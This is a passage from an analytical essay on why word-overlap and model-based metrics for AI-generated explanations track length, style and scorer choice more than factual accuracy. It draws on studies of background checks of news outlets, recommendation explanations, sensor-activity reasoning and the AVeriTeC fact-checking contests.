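In the simplified formula given earlier, F = 10m / (c + 9r), each extra word in the model's text adds 1 to the denominator, and also adds 10 to the numerator if it matches a word in the reference. If the chance of a match is p, an extra word raises F on average whenever p is greater than F/10.

The highest average METEOR score in the table is 0.239, and the word-order penalty can at most halve F, so F is below about 0.48 for every system. An extra word therefore needs less than a 5 percent chance of matching the reference to raise F. Words such as "the", "news" and "bias" will usually match much more often than that until the reference has no unmatched copies left.

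Short texts also have a low maximum METEOR score. Schlichtkrull gives two figures for the length of the references, 303 and 477 tokens. Even at the shorter length, and counting each token as a word, a 115-token text in which every word matches has an F of only 1,150 / (115 + 2,727), or 0.40. The maximum for a 384-token text is 0.97. The instruction to be brief therefore lowers the METEOR score of any model that follows it.

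Across the 16 systems, the correlation between a background check's length and its recall of the reference's facts is only 0.03, so METEOR's higher scores for longer texts don't reflect better coverage of those facts. The clearest example is Llama, whose texts grew from 115 to 322 tokens with retrieval. Its METEOR score rose by three quarters, while its fact recall rose by 0.05 percentage points and its error rate by 0.10.

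Across the eight models, retrieval raised the average METEOR score from 0.145 to 0.183 and fact recall from 26.6 to 27.5 percent. Fact recall generally improves with retrieval, as Nichols and colleagues say, but the improvement looks much larger in METEOR scores than in fact counts.

### How far to trust the fact counts

The near-zero correlations could also be due to weaknesses in the fact counts. Fact recall varies only from 24.5 to 29.9 percent, and some of that variation must be noise from the scorer and the choice of outlets. Because there are only eight models, METEOR's true correlation with fact recall could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.7 to 0.7. The plausible range for its correlation with length is entirely above 0.8.

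The error rate varies more, from 4.8 to 10.5 percent, so METEOR scores had a better chance of reflecting those differences. The system with the highest METEOR score had one of the lowest error rates, but the systems with the second- and third-highest scores had the highest error rates.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is also a weak scorer by current standards, as its results on the references themselves suggest. Nichols and colleagues kept it so they could compare their results with Schlichtkrull's older ones, which used the same scorer. For GPT-3.5-Turbo's own background checks with retrieval, fact recall was 28.2 percent in the new study and 26.1 percent in the old one, and the error rates were 8.1 and 6.3 percent. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) scheduled the model's shutdown for October 23, 2026, so repeating the measurement now probably requires a different scorer.

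The references can be wrong too, as some of the veterinarians' answers were. If an outlet has changed owners since the volunteers wrote about it, the systems with retrieval could be scored lower because their information is newer.

### Human ratings of 108 background checks

Nichols and colleagues also rated 108 of the texts by hand, 27 from each of four models with retrieval. Two of the researchers judged every text without knowing which model had written it. They scored each text from 0 to 2 for clarity and from 0 to 3 for relevance to the outlet, informativeness about its credibility, and verifiability (how easily a reader could check the claims).

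Llama's texts were rated the most informative and verifiable, and GPT-4o-mini's were rated the most relevant. GPT-5-mini came last on all three. METEOR ranks the four models in nearly the opposite order, with GPT-5-mini first and Llama last. Fact recall fits the ratings better, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama have the highest recall.

GPT-5-mini has the lowest error rate of the four models, which doesn't match the ratings. The two results may still be compatible, because the raters could not use a search engine or any other outside source. They judged whether a claim looked checkable, not whether it was true, so a precise but false statement about an outlet's owner could get a high mark for verifiability. The ratings are therefore evidence about usefulness, and they can't show which metric better tracks accuracy.

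They do help explain how a text can be long without being informative. In 8 of its 27 texts, GPT-5-mini commented on the evidence itself, for instance by noting that a list of Democratic candidates doesn't prove that an outlet endorses them. That may be good practice, but it made the texts longer and harder to read. GPT-5-mini's median length was 458 words, compared with 194 to 268 for the other three models.

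Mistral padded its text with generalities. It wrote that *The Jackson Sun*, a local newspaper, tries to be balanced like many local papers but may have leanings that aren't obvious. That sentence is so vague that almost no reference could contradict it, yet it will share some words with nearly any of them. All four models did poorly on local outlets, probably because little has been written about them. Of the 34 texts about local outlets, 71 percent scored 1 or lower for informativeness.

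The two raters agreed closely on every quality except clarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.91 on the other three. But they had designed the criteria themselves, and 27 texts per model is a small sample.

Schlichtkrull had earlier asked 11 researchers to rate how useful background checks were, and concluded that the checks help people. Those ratings covered only one system, so they can't show whether the more useful of two systems would rank higher by METEOR or by the fact counts.

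### Length affects other metrics differently

Scores on metrics that give precision more weight than METEOR does can fall as texts get longer. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for use in German public administration. In one task, the models summarised laws, court decisions and ministry publications, and the researchers compared these summaries with existing or expert-written ones.

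BERTScore fell as summaries became longer relative to their references, with a correlation of -0.37. The version used here gives precision and recall equal weight, so extra words without a good match in the reference lower the score. The fact-based metric had a correlation of about zero with relative length. It uses GPT-4o mini to split the summary and the reference into claims and check each set against the other, then combines precision and recall into F1.

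The two metrics sometimes ranked the same model very differently. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked 29th on BERTScore but second on the fact-based metric. Mistral Large 3 ranked 16th on BERTScore and first on the fact-based metric. Dalerci and colleagues traced these gaps to six models whose summaries were on average more than three times as long as the references. The other 33 models ranked similarly on both metrics, so length matters mainly when a model doesn't follow the expected format.

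The fact-based score didn't fall as well, which is surprising at first because a longer summary should contain more claims that the reference doesn't support. Dalerci and colleagues observed that the scorer condensed long summaries into about as many claims as short ones, which filtered out the padding. This is useful if the scorer omits only empty phrasing, but it could also leave out false details, and we can't tell from the zero correlation between score and length whether it does.

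In *MEDIAREF*, too, length had almost no correlation with the fact counts, at 0.03 for fact recall and -0.05 for the error rate, although a longer text has more opportunities to state both right and wrong facts. In the original study, Schlichtkrull gave length as the reason a Llama model stated more of both.

Factual precision can also fall with length because longer texts contain a larger share of errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked every fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google. Precision was 94.5 percent at about 100 words and 90.5 percent at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

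Zhao and colleagues put a false detail in the first sentence of a biography and let the model continue, to test whether early mistakes were causing later ones. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2 percent of facts supported, against 90.8). They suggest that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details. If so, the longer text deserves its lower score, because a larger share of it is wrong. But when one model writes 100 words and another writes 500, the difference between their scores partly reflects length.

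Differences in answer length can create most of an apparent difference between models. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer 11,528 opinion questions from Reddit, which have no factually correct answer, and compared the answers with people's replies. The models' average answer length ranged from 12 to 33 words. The largest gap between two models on the precision half of BERTScore was 0.63 standard deviations, normally considered a moderate difference, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers removed the effect of length.

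Such a correction would help METEOR, but it can't make a word-overlap score measure accuracy. A fact-based score avoids much of the length problem, but it depends on which model does the scoring. Dalerci and colleagues had three models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, apply the fact-based metric to the same 200 summaries. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55, below the 0.67 that researchers conventionally accept. For short answers to questions, which leave less room for interpretation, it was 0.68.

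Running the same scorer again changed the results much less than switching to another one, so averaging repeated runs wouldn't remove the differences between scorers. *MÖVE* will soon face this problem because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini, which the benchmark uses for scoring, on January 14, 2027. If the benchmark then adds new models with a different scorer, their scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless the researchers rescore the old summaries with the new scorer.

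## Product recommendation explanations: similar wording, unsupported statements

In *MÖVE*, different scorer models often gave the same summary different factual scores. The choice of scorer matters even more in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025), which tests six systems that explain why a particular shopper would like or dislike a product. Two scorers ranked these systems in nearly opposite orders.

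### From a review to a reference

Shops rarely have an expert explanation of why a customer liked a sweater, but they often have the customer's review. Kabongo and Guigue used about 1.1 million Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones. They chose ten topics for each category, such as fit and material for clothes. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, extracted atomic statements from each review and labelled each with a topic and a sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). Reviews contained four or five statements on average.

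In their example, a buyer writes that a sweater was a gift for a sister, the material feels cheap, it runs true to size and the design is cute. The buyer also mentions shopping with the brand for years. The model drops the statements about the gift and the brand, which don't describe the sweater, and keeps the other three. Fixed rules then turn these into a reference explanation. The first sentence begins "The user would appreciate this product because" and gives the design. The second begins "However, they may dislike that" and gives the material, and the third begins "They seem indifferent to" and gives the sizing.

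To score a system, Kabongo and Guigue split its explanation into n statements and the reference into m statements. A scorer model, Llama 3.1 8B, rates how well a text supports each statement. Then:

- precision P = (sum of the reference's support for each of the system's statements) / n
- recall R = (sum of the system's support for each of the reference's statements) / m

Suppose a system writes that the buyer will like the sweater's cute design and its warmth. If the scorer gives each statement 1 if it is supported and 0 if it isn't, precision is 1/2, because the reference doesn't mention warmth. Recall is 1/3, because the system left out the material and the sizing. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.4.

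The sweater may well be warm, though. The system writes its explanation without seeing the review, so precision partly measures how well it guesses what this buyer will mention. The average product has between 51 and 85 statements across all its reviews, and a system that picks a true statement from another customer's review can still get no credit. Low precision shows that the buyer's review doesn't support many of the statements, but not how many are false, so it doesn't establish the frequent hallucination that Kabongo and Guigue infer from it.

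### What the gap with BERTScore shows

The systems' BERTScores lie between 0.81 and 0.90, while their precision lies between 4.4 and 32.9 percent. NRT and Att2Seq are recurrent networks, an older design. CER, PETER and PEPLER are transformers, and XRec is built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. This is their precision in percent:

| System | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports | Phones |
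|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Att2Seq | 23.3 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| CER | 19.1 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| PETER | 18.5 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| PEPLER | 15.7 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| XRec | 23.0 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 32.3 |

Recall is mostly lower still, from 0.3 percent for NRT on sports equipment to 29.9 percent for XRec on beauty products.

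Kabongo and Guigue call the gap between the two ranges dramatic, but the two scales aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't prove that BERTScore misranks the systems. As with the compressed scores of the ten AI systems, the ranks matter more than the size of the gap.

Att2Seq ranked first on most of the similarity metrics and first or second on precision in every category. XRec ranked near the bottom on similarity, below even NRT for clothes, but it had the highest precision in four categories and was only 0.3 points behind Att2Seq for toys. If the precision figures are right, a developer who chose by similarity would have rejected the system whose statements were best supported by the reviews.

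### Two scorers, two rankings

Kabongo and Guigue also scored the explanations with DeBERTa, an entailment model, meaning a model trained to say whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. It compares each of the system's statements with each statement in the reference, one pair at a time, and keeps the best match. Precision is then the average, over the system's statements, of the highest probability that any reference statement supports it. In percent:

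| System | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.7 | 22.2 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 24.8 |
| Att2Seq | 9.2 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| CER | 8.1 | 21.1 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| PETER | 8.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| PEPLER | 7.3 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| XRec | 5.4 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 10.4 |

XRec now ranks last in exactly the four categories where the language model ranked it first. On phones, NRT moves from last to first. The rank correlation between the two precision columns is 0.60 for toys but negative for the other categories: -0.37 for beauty products, -0.71 for clothes, -0.77 for sports equipment and -0.94 for phones. The test sets contain at least 22,000 reviews per category, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

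Whether the similarity metrics misrank these systems depends on which precision scorer is more accurate. The metrics badly underrated XRec if the language model is more accurate, but if the entailment model is, XRec's low similarity scores were correct and Att2Seq was overrated.

Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to the language model processing the whole reference, while the entailment model processes one statement at a time and can miss support spread over several. They also note that a system can get high precision by making only a few statements that are common in the reviews. NRT's result on phones is consistent with this, since the entailment model gives it the highest precision but a recall of only 3.7 percent. The two scorers agree better on recall, where their rank correlations are positive in all five categories.

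They prefer the language model because it keeps the full context and its results are more stable across categories. But a scorer can be consistently too lenient. For example, a small language model might accept "the fabric is soft and comfortable" when the review says only that the fabric is soft, while the entailment model might reject it. Such leniency would favour a system that writes more detailed statements.

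Only a comparison with human labels could settle this, and Kabongo and Guigue don't report one for either scorer. They did regularly inspect the extracted statements by hand, but good extraction doesn't guarantee good scoring. Their conference slides list a "small" inconsistency between the two kinds of metric as a limitation. "Small" fits the overall conclusion, since all six systems score low on both scorers, but it doesn't fit the rankings.

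The language model's own figures are another reason for caution. For NRT on toys, average precision is 4.4 percent and average recall is 6.7 percent, but average F1 is only 0.9 percent. An explanation's F1 can't be lower than the smaller of its precision and recall, so the explanations with some precision must mostly be different from those with some recall. Vague statements could cause part of this, because "really cute design" supports "nice design" but not the reverse. Inconsistent scoring could cause the rest.

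A follow-up, *Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026), proposes a benchmark that avoids the need for a scorer by changing the task. Instead of writing an explanation, a system ranks statements that language models have already extracted from reviews, and a statement counts as correct if it belongs to the review in question. A second language model filters the extracted statements, and people checked a sample for whether each was relevant to the product and carried a single opinion. Because the system only ranks existing statements, it can't invent any, but it can still choose wrong ones. For example, if it may choose from the whole dataset, it can pick a statement that another customer made about a different product.

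### How the reference's style affects the score

The six systems also rank differently depending on the type of reference. When Kabongo and Guigue had the systems generate reviews and compared the results with real reviews, the transformers scored higher on similarity than the recurrent networks. But Att2Seq, a recurrent network, did best when the references were the rule-built explanations.

Those explanations all use the same few phrases, so an explanation can score well on word overlap even when its statements are unsupported. In the sweater reference, 16 of the 31 words come from the fixed openings of the three sentences. Suppose a system has learned these openings and writes: "The user would appreciate this product because wool keeps people warm. However, they may dislike that sleeves are short. They seem indifferent to washing instructions." The reference supports none of these three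 statements, but all 16 opening words match in three long runs, and the METEOR score on exact matches is 0.52. "Cute design, cheap material, true to size" gets all three statements right but scores 0.22.

XRec may have scored lower on similarity because it departed from the fixed phrases more often than the others, but Kabongo and Guigue didn't test that.

### A baseline that wrote the references

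A system can also score higher if it wrote the references. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) used FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, to write explanations for recommendations of films and local businesses. Zhang used these explanations to train a much smaller model called Prism and as the references in the evaluation. FLAN-T5-XXL was also included as a baseline, so its explanations were compared with others it had written.

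Thirty graduate students rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, which here means being grounded in the user's history. These are the results for films:

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.295 | 0.289 | 2.92 |
| Prism | 0.257 | 0.359 | 4.12 |
| Prism without user data | 0.248 | 0.355 | 4.05 |
| PEPLER | 0.213 | 0.325 | 3.36 |
| BART, untrained for the task | 0.176 | 0.269 | 3.20 |
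| Att2Seq | 0.171 | 0.259 | 2.91 |

FLAN-T5-XXL has the highest ROUGE-L score and almost the lowest faithfulness rating. ROUGE-L ranks the other five systems in the same order as their faithfulness ratings. On the business recommendations, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness is 0.90 without FLAN-T5-XXL and 0.09 with it. Including one system that shares its origin with the references is therefore enough to make ROUGE-L rank systems poorly by faithfulness when it otherwise ranks them well. However, five systems are a small sample, and Prism had learned from FLAN-T5-XXL's explanations, so Prism's ROUGE-L score probably also benefits from a shared style.

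BERTScore did better here, since it ranked both versions of Prism above FLAN-T5-XXL, as the students did.

Zhang gives the example of recommending *Back to the Future* to someone who had watched *E.T.* and *Star Wars*. According to the reference explanation, the film is based on *The Wizard of Oz* and influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 14 years later. FLAN-T5-XXL's new explanation lists the same two films as influences. A correct alternative describes the film as a classic 1980s science-fiction adventure similar to others in the user's history.

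Zhang gives ROUGE-L scores of 0.75 for the false explanation and 0.15 for the correct one. Recalculating them from the printed sentences gives about 0.56 and 0.06, so the false explanation still scores higher. METEOR would also score it higher, at about 0.87 compared with 0.03 for the correct one. Both metrics measure agreement with the reference, which is wrong in this example.

### Learning the teacher's vocabulary

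A system can also learn the reference's style through training. In *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), small language models use data from body-worn motion sensors to identify what someone is doing, such as walking or opening a drawer, and explain how the signals support that answer. A much larger teacher model, Qwen 3.5 122B, wrote both the explanations the small models learned from and the references used to test them.

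The trained models averaged between 0.58 and 0.61 on METEOR across seven datasets, while models that Rastogi and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step averaged between 0.25 and 0.32. Training raised the score of one small model, Gemma 4 4B, from 0.32 to 0.61. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this gap of about 0.3 to the trained models' use of the teacher's terminology and structure.

The 30-point gap could also reflect accuracy. Trained Gemma identified 84 percent of the activities correctly and prompted Gemma only 13 percent, so the prompted model was usually explaining a wrong answer. The trained model's own mistakes make it possible to separate accuracy from style. Its explanations averaged 0.61 when it named the right activity and 0.58 when it named the wrong one. Getting the activity right therefore raised the score by about 3 points, so most of the gap comes from style and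 other details shared with the teacher.

Rastogi and colleagues then altered the references in two ways and rescored the same explanations. In one version, they reworded the text but kept the evidence. In the other, they kept the wording but replaced the cited sensors, and the links between observations and conclusions, with plausible but wrong ones. A good metric's scores should stay the same after the first change and change sharply after the second.

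| Reference | METEOR | BERTScore | Observations | Inferences | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.610 | 0.956 | 21.5 | 39.2 | 76.1 |
| Reworded | 0.564 | 0.951 | 22.5 | 37.9 | 75.2 |
| Wrong evidence | 0.549 | 0.952 | 22.7 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

Harmless rewording lowered METEOR three quarters as much as wrong evidence did, and it lowered BERTScore slightly more. The last three columns come from Semantic Node Match, a metric that Rastogi and colleagues designed. It uses a language model to match each step of an explanation with a step in the reference. The scores for inferences and the overall conclusion fell sharply only when the evidence was wrong, as they should.

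The score for observations did not fall when the evidence was wrong. That is odd, because an observation should match only if it cites the same sensor as the reference. Either the alteration left most of those citations unchanged or this part of the metric doesn't work as intended.

Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that Semantic Node Match also depends on the teacher. If the teacher misread a signal, a trained model that repeats the mistake scores well on both METEOR and Semantic Node Match. To check the explanations against the signals themselves, Rastogi and colleagues asked five experts to rate a sample, which averaged 4.15 out of 5 for being supported by the sensor data. They didn't report how those ratings correlate with METEOR.

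## The AVeriTeC fact-checking contest: from METEOR to fact matching

In 2024, fact-checking systems competed in a contest based on the AVeriTeC claims. The organisers first scored entries with a version of METEOR, but its scores had almost no relation to human ratings, so a year later the organisers switched to a fact-based metric. Both metrics have been tested on the same 278 human-rated texts, which makes this one of the most direct comparisons available.

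The texts in this contest are evidence for a verdict rather than free-form explanations. For each claim, a system had to find evidence on the web and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, didn't ask entrants for a written justification. The reference evidence consists of questions and answers. For the claim that the USA has reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years, the answers give the total for 2007, the lower total for 2017 and an estimated rise in 2018. A good explanation would need these facts, but it would also have to connect them to the verdict, which the contest doesn't test.

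### How Hungarian METEOR worked

The 2024 metric takes its name from the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. It has three steps:

1. Compute METEOR between each of the system's question-answer items and each reference item.
2. Pair the items one to one so that the total is as high as possible.
3. Divide the total by the number of reference items.

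Suppose a system submits items A and B, the reference has three items, and the METEOR scores are:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best pairing matches A with reference 2 and B with reference 1, for a total of 0.8. Reference 3 has no partner and contributes zero, so the score is 0.8 / 3, or 0.27.

A correct verdict counted only if this score was at least 0.25. A fourth reference item that matched nothing would lower the score to 0.20, and the system would get no credit for the claim, even for a correct verdict. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, got credit for 63 percent of the claims, compared with 11 percent for the organisers' baseline system.

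Entrants adapted to the metric. The rules allowed evidence in any format, but most teams wrote questions and answers because METEOR compared their text with questions and answers. Only the first 10 items counted and extra ones carried no penalty, so many teams also submitted as much as the rules allowed. Across the 21 entries and the baseline, the correlation between the average number of items (up to 10) and Hungarian METEOR was 0.85. Strong teams may have found more evidence, but some of the gain was artificial. Several teams noticed that repeating a question could raise their score slightly. When the organisers added two copies of every question to the baseline's evidence, its Hungarian METEOR score rose by 2 points.

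In the example above, if the system submits A twice, the two copies can be matched to references 1 and 2, and B to reference 3. The score then rises from 0.27 to 0.33, although the system has added no new facts.

### Wrong salaries and empty answers

One highly scored entry concerned the claim that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The system's evidence repeats both figures, but the reference evidence gives £21,588 and £23,720. For the 2018 item, the system's question has almost the same wording as the reference question, so the METEOR score on exact matches is 0.65 even though the salary is wrong. The correct salary would have raised the score only to 0.73.

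An item can also score well without containing an answer. In another highly scored entry, the system's question was whether the journalist Ravish Kumar supported the AAP, an Indian political party, and its answer was "No answer could be found." In one reference item, the question is whether Kumar tweeted about the party, and the answer is the same. The two items share 8 words, 5 of them from that answer, and the METEOR score is again 0.65. The human rater gave the whole entry the lowest mark for how well it covered the reference evidence.

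The organisers also checked whether the top four teams' answers followed from the web pages they cited. For each team, they read 20 of the more doubtful answers, which an entailment model had failed to confirm. The cited pages supported all 20 answers from TUDA_MAI, 19 from HUMANE, 17 from CTU AIC and 12 from Dunamu-ml. Yet Dunamu-ml had the contest's highest Hungarian METEOR score. Its lead was tiny, but a metric that tracked accuracy should have ranked it below TUDA_MAI, whose answers were all copied from the sources.

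### The human ratings

Thirteen of the competing teams rated samples of other teams' evidence from 1 to 5 on five qualities. After removing unusable entries and test items, the organisers had 278 rated texts. These are the Spearman correlations with Hungarian METEOR:

| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the reference evidence | 0.01 |
| Relevance to the claim | 0.01 |
| Consistency | 0.04 |
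| Coherence | 0.08 |
| Repetition (5 means none) | 0.12 |

Even the highest correlation, for repetition, falls just short of statistical significance. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the correlations low and say the contest needs better scoring methods.

None of the five qualities is factual accuracy. Coverage comes closest, but the rater gave the teacher salary entry 5 out of 5 for coverage even though its figures contradicted the reference. Correct evidence can also score low on coverage, because a system can establish the same verdict with different facts.

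Hungarian METEOR did better at ranking teams than at judging single texts, as METEOR often does. Across the 21 teams, the correlation between a team's average score and its average coverage rating was 0.51, though with so few teams the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.77. Some teams placed very differently in the two rankings, although the organisers describe the rankings as similar, with only minor shifts. The team called Factors came last in the contest but sixth for coverage, while HUMANE came second in the contest and was among the bottom seven for coverage. Some of the difference arises because each team's average coverage rating is based on only about 13 ratings. Factors also submitted only one item per claim, while the references average almost three, so most reference items had nothing to be paired with and counted as zero.

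### Ev2R: matching facts and predicting the verdict

In *Ev2R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), who had all helped organise the contest, proposed a replacement for METEOR. One part of their metric matches facts, and the other predicts the verdict.

The first half adapts FActScore. A scorer model receives the claim, the system's evidence and the reference evidence, and works through these steps:

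1. It splits the system's evidence into atomic facts and checks whether the reference supports each one.
2. It splits the reference evidence into atomic facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports each one.
3. It counts the supported facts on each side.

These counts give factual precision and recall. The prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a true fact that the reference doesn't mention lowers precision.

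The second half is meant to give credit for valid evidence that differs from the reference. DeBERTa, the entailment model that Kabongo and Guigue used on product explanations, serves here as a verdict classifier. Akhtar and colleagues trained it on several fact-checking datasets to read a claim with its evidence and assign a probability to each verdict. The probability of the correct verdict is the score for this half. The two halves have equal weight:

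Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × probability of the correct verdict

One contest entry checked the claim that Nigeria is the world's fifth-largest receiver of money sent home by citizens abroad. The reference names the top five countries and puts Nigeria seventh. The system's evidence defines such payments and puts Nigeria sixth. A strict scorer model would find that neither text supports any fact in the other, so F1 would be zero. But both texts refute the claim. If the classifier gave "refuted" a probability of 0.9, Ev2R would be 0.45.

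The same example shows that the classifier half can give credit to false evidence if it points to the right conclusion. Sixth and seventh can't both be right for the same year, yet either one leads to the correct verdict.

### Ev2R and METEOR on the same ratings

Akhtar and colleagues tested Ev2R on the 278 texts from the 2024 contest. They added another human judgement, verdict agreement, which records whether the system's evidence leads to the same verdict as the reference evidence. These are the Spearman correlations:

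| Metric | Verdict agreement | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| BLEU | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hungarian METEOR | -0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ev2R, GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ev2R, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Ev2R, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Ev2R, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Ordinary METEOR, computed on the whole evidence text, correlated better with the ratings than the Hungarian version that the contest used. So noisy ratings can't be the main reason for Hungarian METEOR's near-zero correlations. A likelier reason is that it assigns a zero to every unmatched reference item, which makes the score depend heavily on how many items a system submits.

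Ev2R with GPT-4o is far ahead of METEOR on verdict agreement (0.50 against 0.15). The difference on coverage is much smaller, with METEOR at 0.23 and Ev2R between 0.22 and 0.34. The large gain on verdict agreement is less impressive because the classifier half of Ev2R uses the correct verdict, and verdict agreement measures whether the evidence leads to that verdict.

Separating the halves confirms this:

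| Part of Ev2R | Verdict agreement | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict classifier alone | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Fact F1, GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Fact recall, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Fact recall, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fact recall, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fact recall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | -0.19 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The classifier alone reaches a correlation of 0.49 for verdict agreement. Adding GPT-4o's fact matching raises this by only 0.01, and adding any other model's lowers it. Fact matching is more useful for coverage, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall score reaches a correlation of 0.40, higher than the classifier and every version of the combined score. For researchers interested in the facts themselves, recall is a better measure than the combined Ev2R score.

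Akhtar and colleagues also used VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits. It includes pairs of nearly identical passages in which a small factual difference makes one support a claim and the other refute it. Word overlap should be a poor guide here, and METEOR's correlation with verdict agreement was only 0.03. For fact recall, the correlation was 0.23 using GPT-4o and 0.25 using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is higher but still weak for a test in which a single detail often decides the verdict.

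### Does the scorer model matter?

Akhtar and colleagues write that the choice of model has "only a limited effect" on Ev2R's overall performance. That is fair for coverage if Gemini 1.5 Flash is left out, since the other three versions of Ev2R lie between 0.32 and 0.34. It's hard to defend for verdict agreement, where the combined scores range from 0.13 to 0.50 and fact recall ranges from -0.19 with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.31 with GPT-4o.

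The negative result for Flash is suspect. An appendix lists this correlation as -0.05, with a p-value of 0.875. With 278 texts, a correlation of -0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.4, while 0.875 fits a sample of about 12. If most of Flash's outputs were missing or unusable, its correlations on these texts mean very little, including the high one for relevance. On VitaminC, Flash's fact recall did as well as GPT-4o's, at 0.23, so Flash probably wasn't useless for scoring.

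The results with Llama 3.1 70B are better evidence that the choice of scorer matters. Fact recall scored by Llama had a correlation with verdict agreement of 0.13 on the contest texts and 0.02 on VitaminC, compared with 0.31 and 0.23 for GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with this open model would have made the metric much worse for identifying evidence that supports the right verdict.

### Rewording, repetition and shuffled words

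Akhtar and colleagues also altered the evidence on purpose, much as Rastogi and colleagues altered their references. Some changes left the meaning intact, while others removed or destroyed information. The table gives the change in each score in percent, with GPT-4o as the scorer model:

| Change to the evidence | Should the score fall? | METEOR | Fact precision | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
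| Large parts removed | Yes | -30.6 | -21.2 | -59.5 |
| All words shuffled | Yes | -32.3 | -6.8 | -6.0 |
| Synonyms substituted | No | -8.2 | -11.6 | -11.3 |
| Numerals spelled out | No | -8.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Typos added or common words dropped | No | -11.5 | -4.3 | -3.9 |
| Sentences repeated | No | -26.2 | 0.0 | -0.1 |
| Unrelated sentence added | No | -31.8 | -28.7 | -2.2 |

Fact recall did best overall. It fell by more than half when information was removed, and it barely changed when sentences were repeated or an unrelated one was added. Precision fell when an unrelated sentence was added, which is arguably correct, since the reference doesn't support that sentence.

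Repetition lowered ordinary METEOR by 26 percent but raised Hungarian METEOR in the contest. Ordinary METEOR drops because repeated words make the text longer without adding matches. The Hungarian version treats each copy as a separate item, which can be paired with a reference item that would otherwise have no match.

Two results showed weaknesses in fact matching. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score slightly more than it lowered the score of METEOR, which has its own synonym matching. ROUGE and BLEU, which don't, fell by 37 and 52 percent. Shuffling all the words into nonsense lowered the fact-matching score by only 6 or 7 percent, probably because GPT-4o could guess the original statements from the jumbled words. This is a defect in a metric, because a garbled text could get almost full marks.

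None of these changes replaced a true fact with a false one, for example by changing £23,720 to £22,000. The tests therefore give stronger evidence that fact recall measures missing information than that it detects errors.

### The 2025 contest

For the next contest, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, replaced Hungarian METEOR with the fact recall part of Ev2R, leaving out precision and the verdict classifier. A correct verdict now counted only if the system's evidence supported more than half of the reference's facts. The organisers chose recall so that systems wouldn't lose points for useful background information. But a system also loses no points for adding false statements, as long as its first 10 evidence items include enough of the reference's facts.

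The organisers again collected human ratings, this time for 198 texts. Fact recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with coverage and 0.24 with relevance. The organisers contrast these results with the previous year's near-zero figures, although the texts, systems and most of the raters had changed. Ordinary METEOR's correlation of 0.23 with coverage is a fairer baseline than Hungarian METEOR's 0.01, and fact recall's 0.40 is a moderate improvement on it.

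The new metric changed the ranking completely. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, the winning team's own paper, reprints the old and new contest scores for six teams and the baseline. I have set them beside the coverage ratings that the organisers published:

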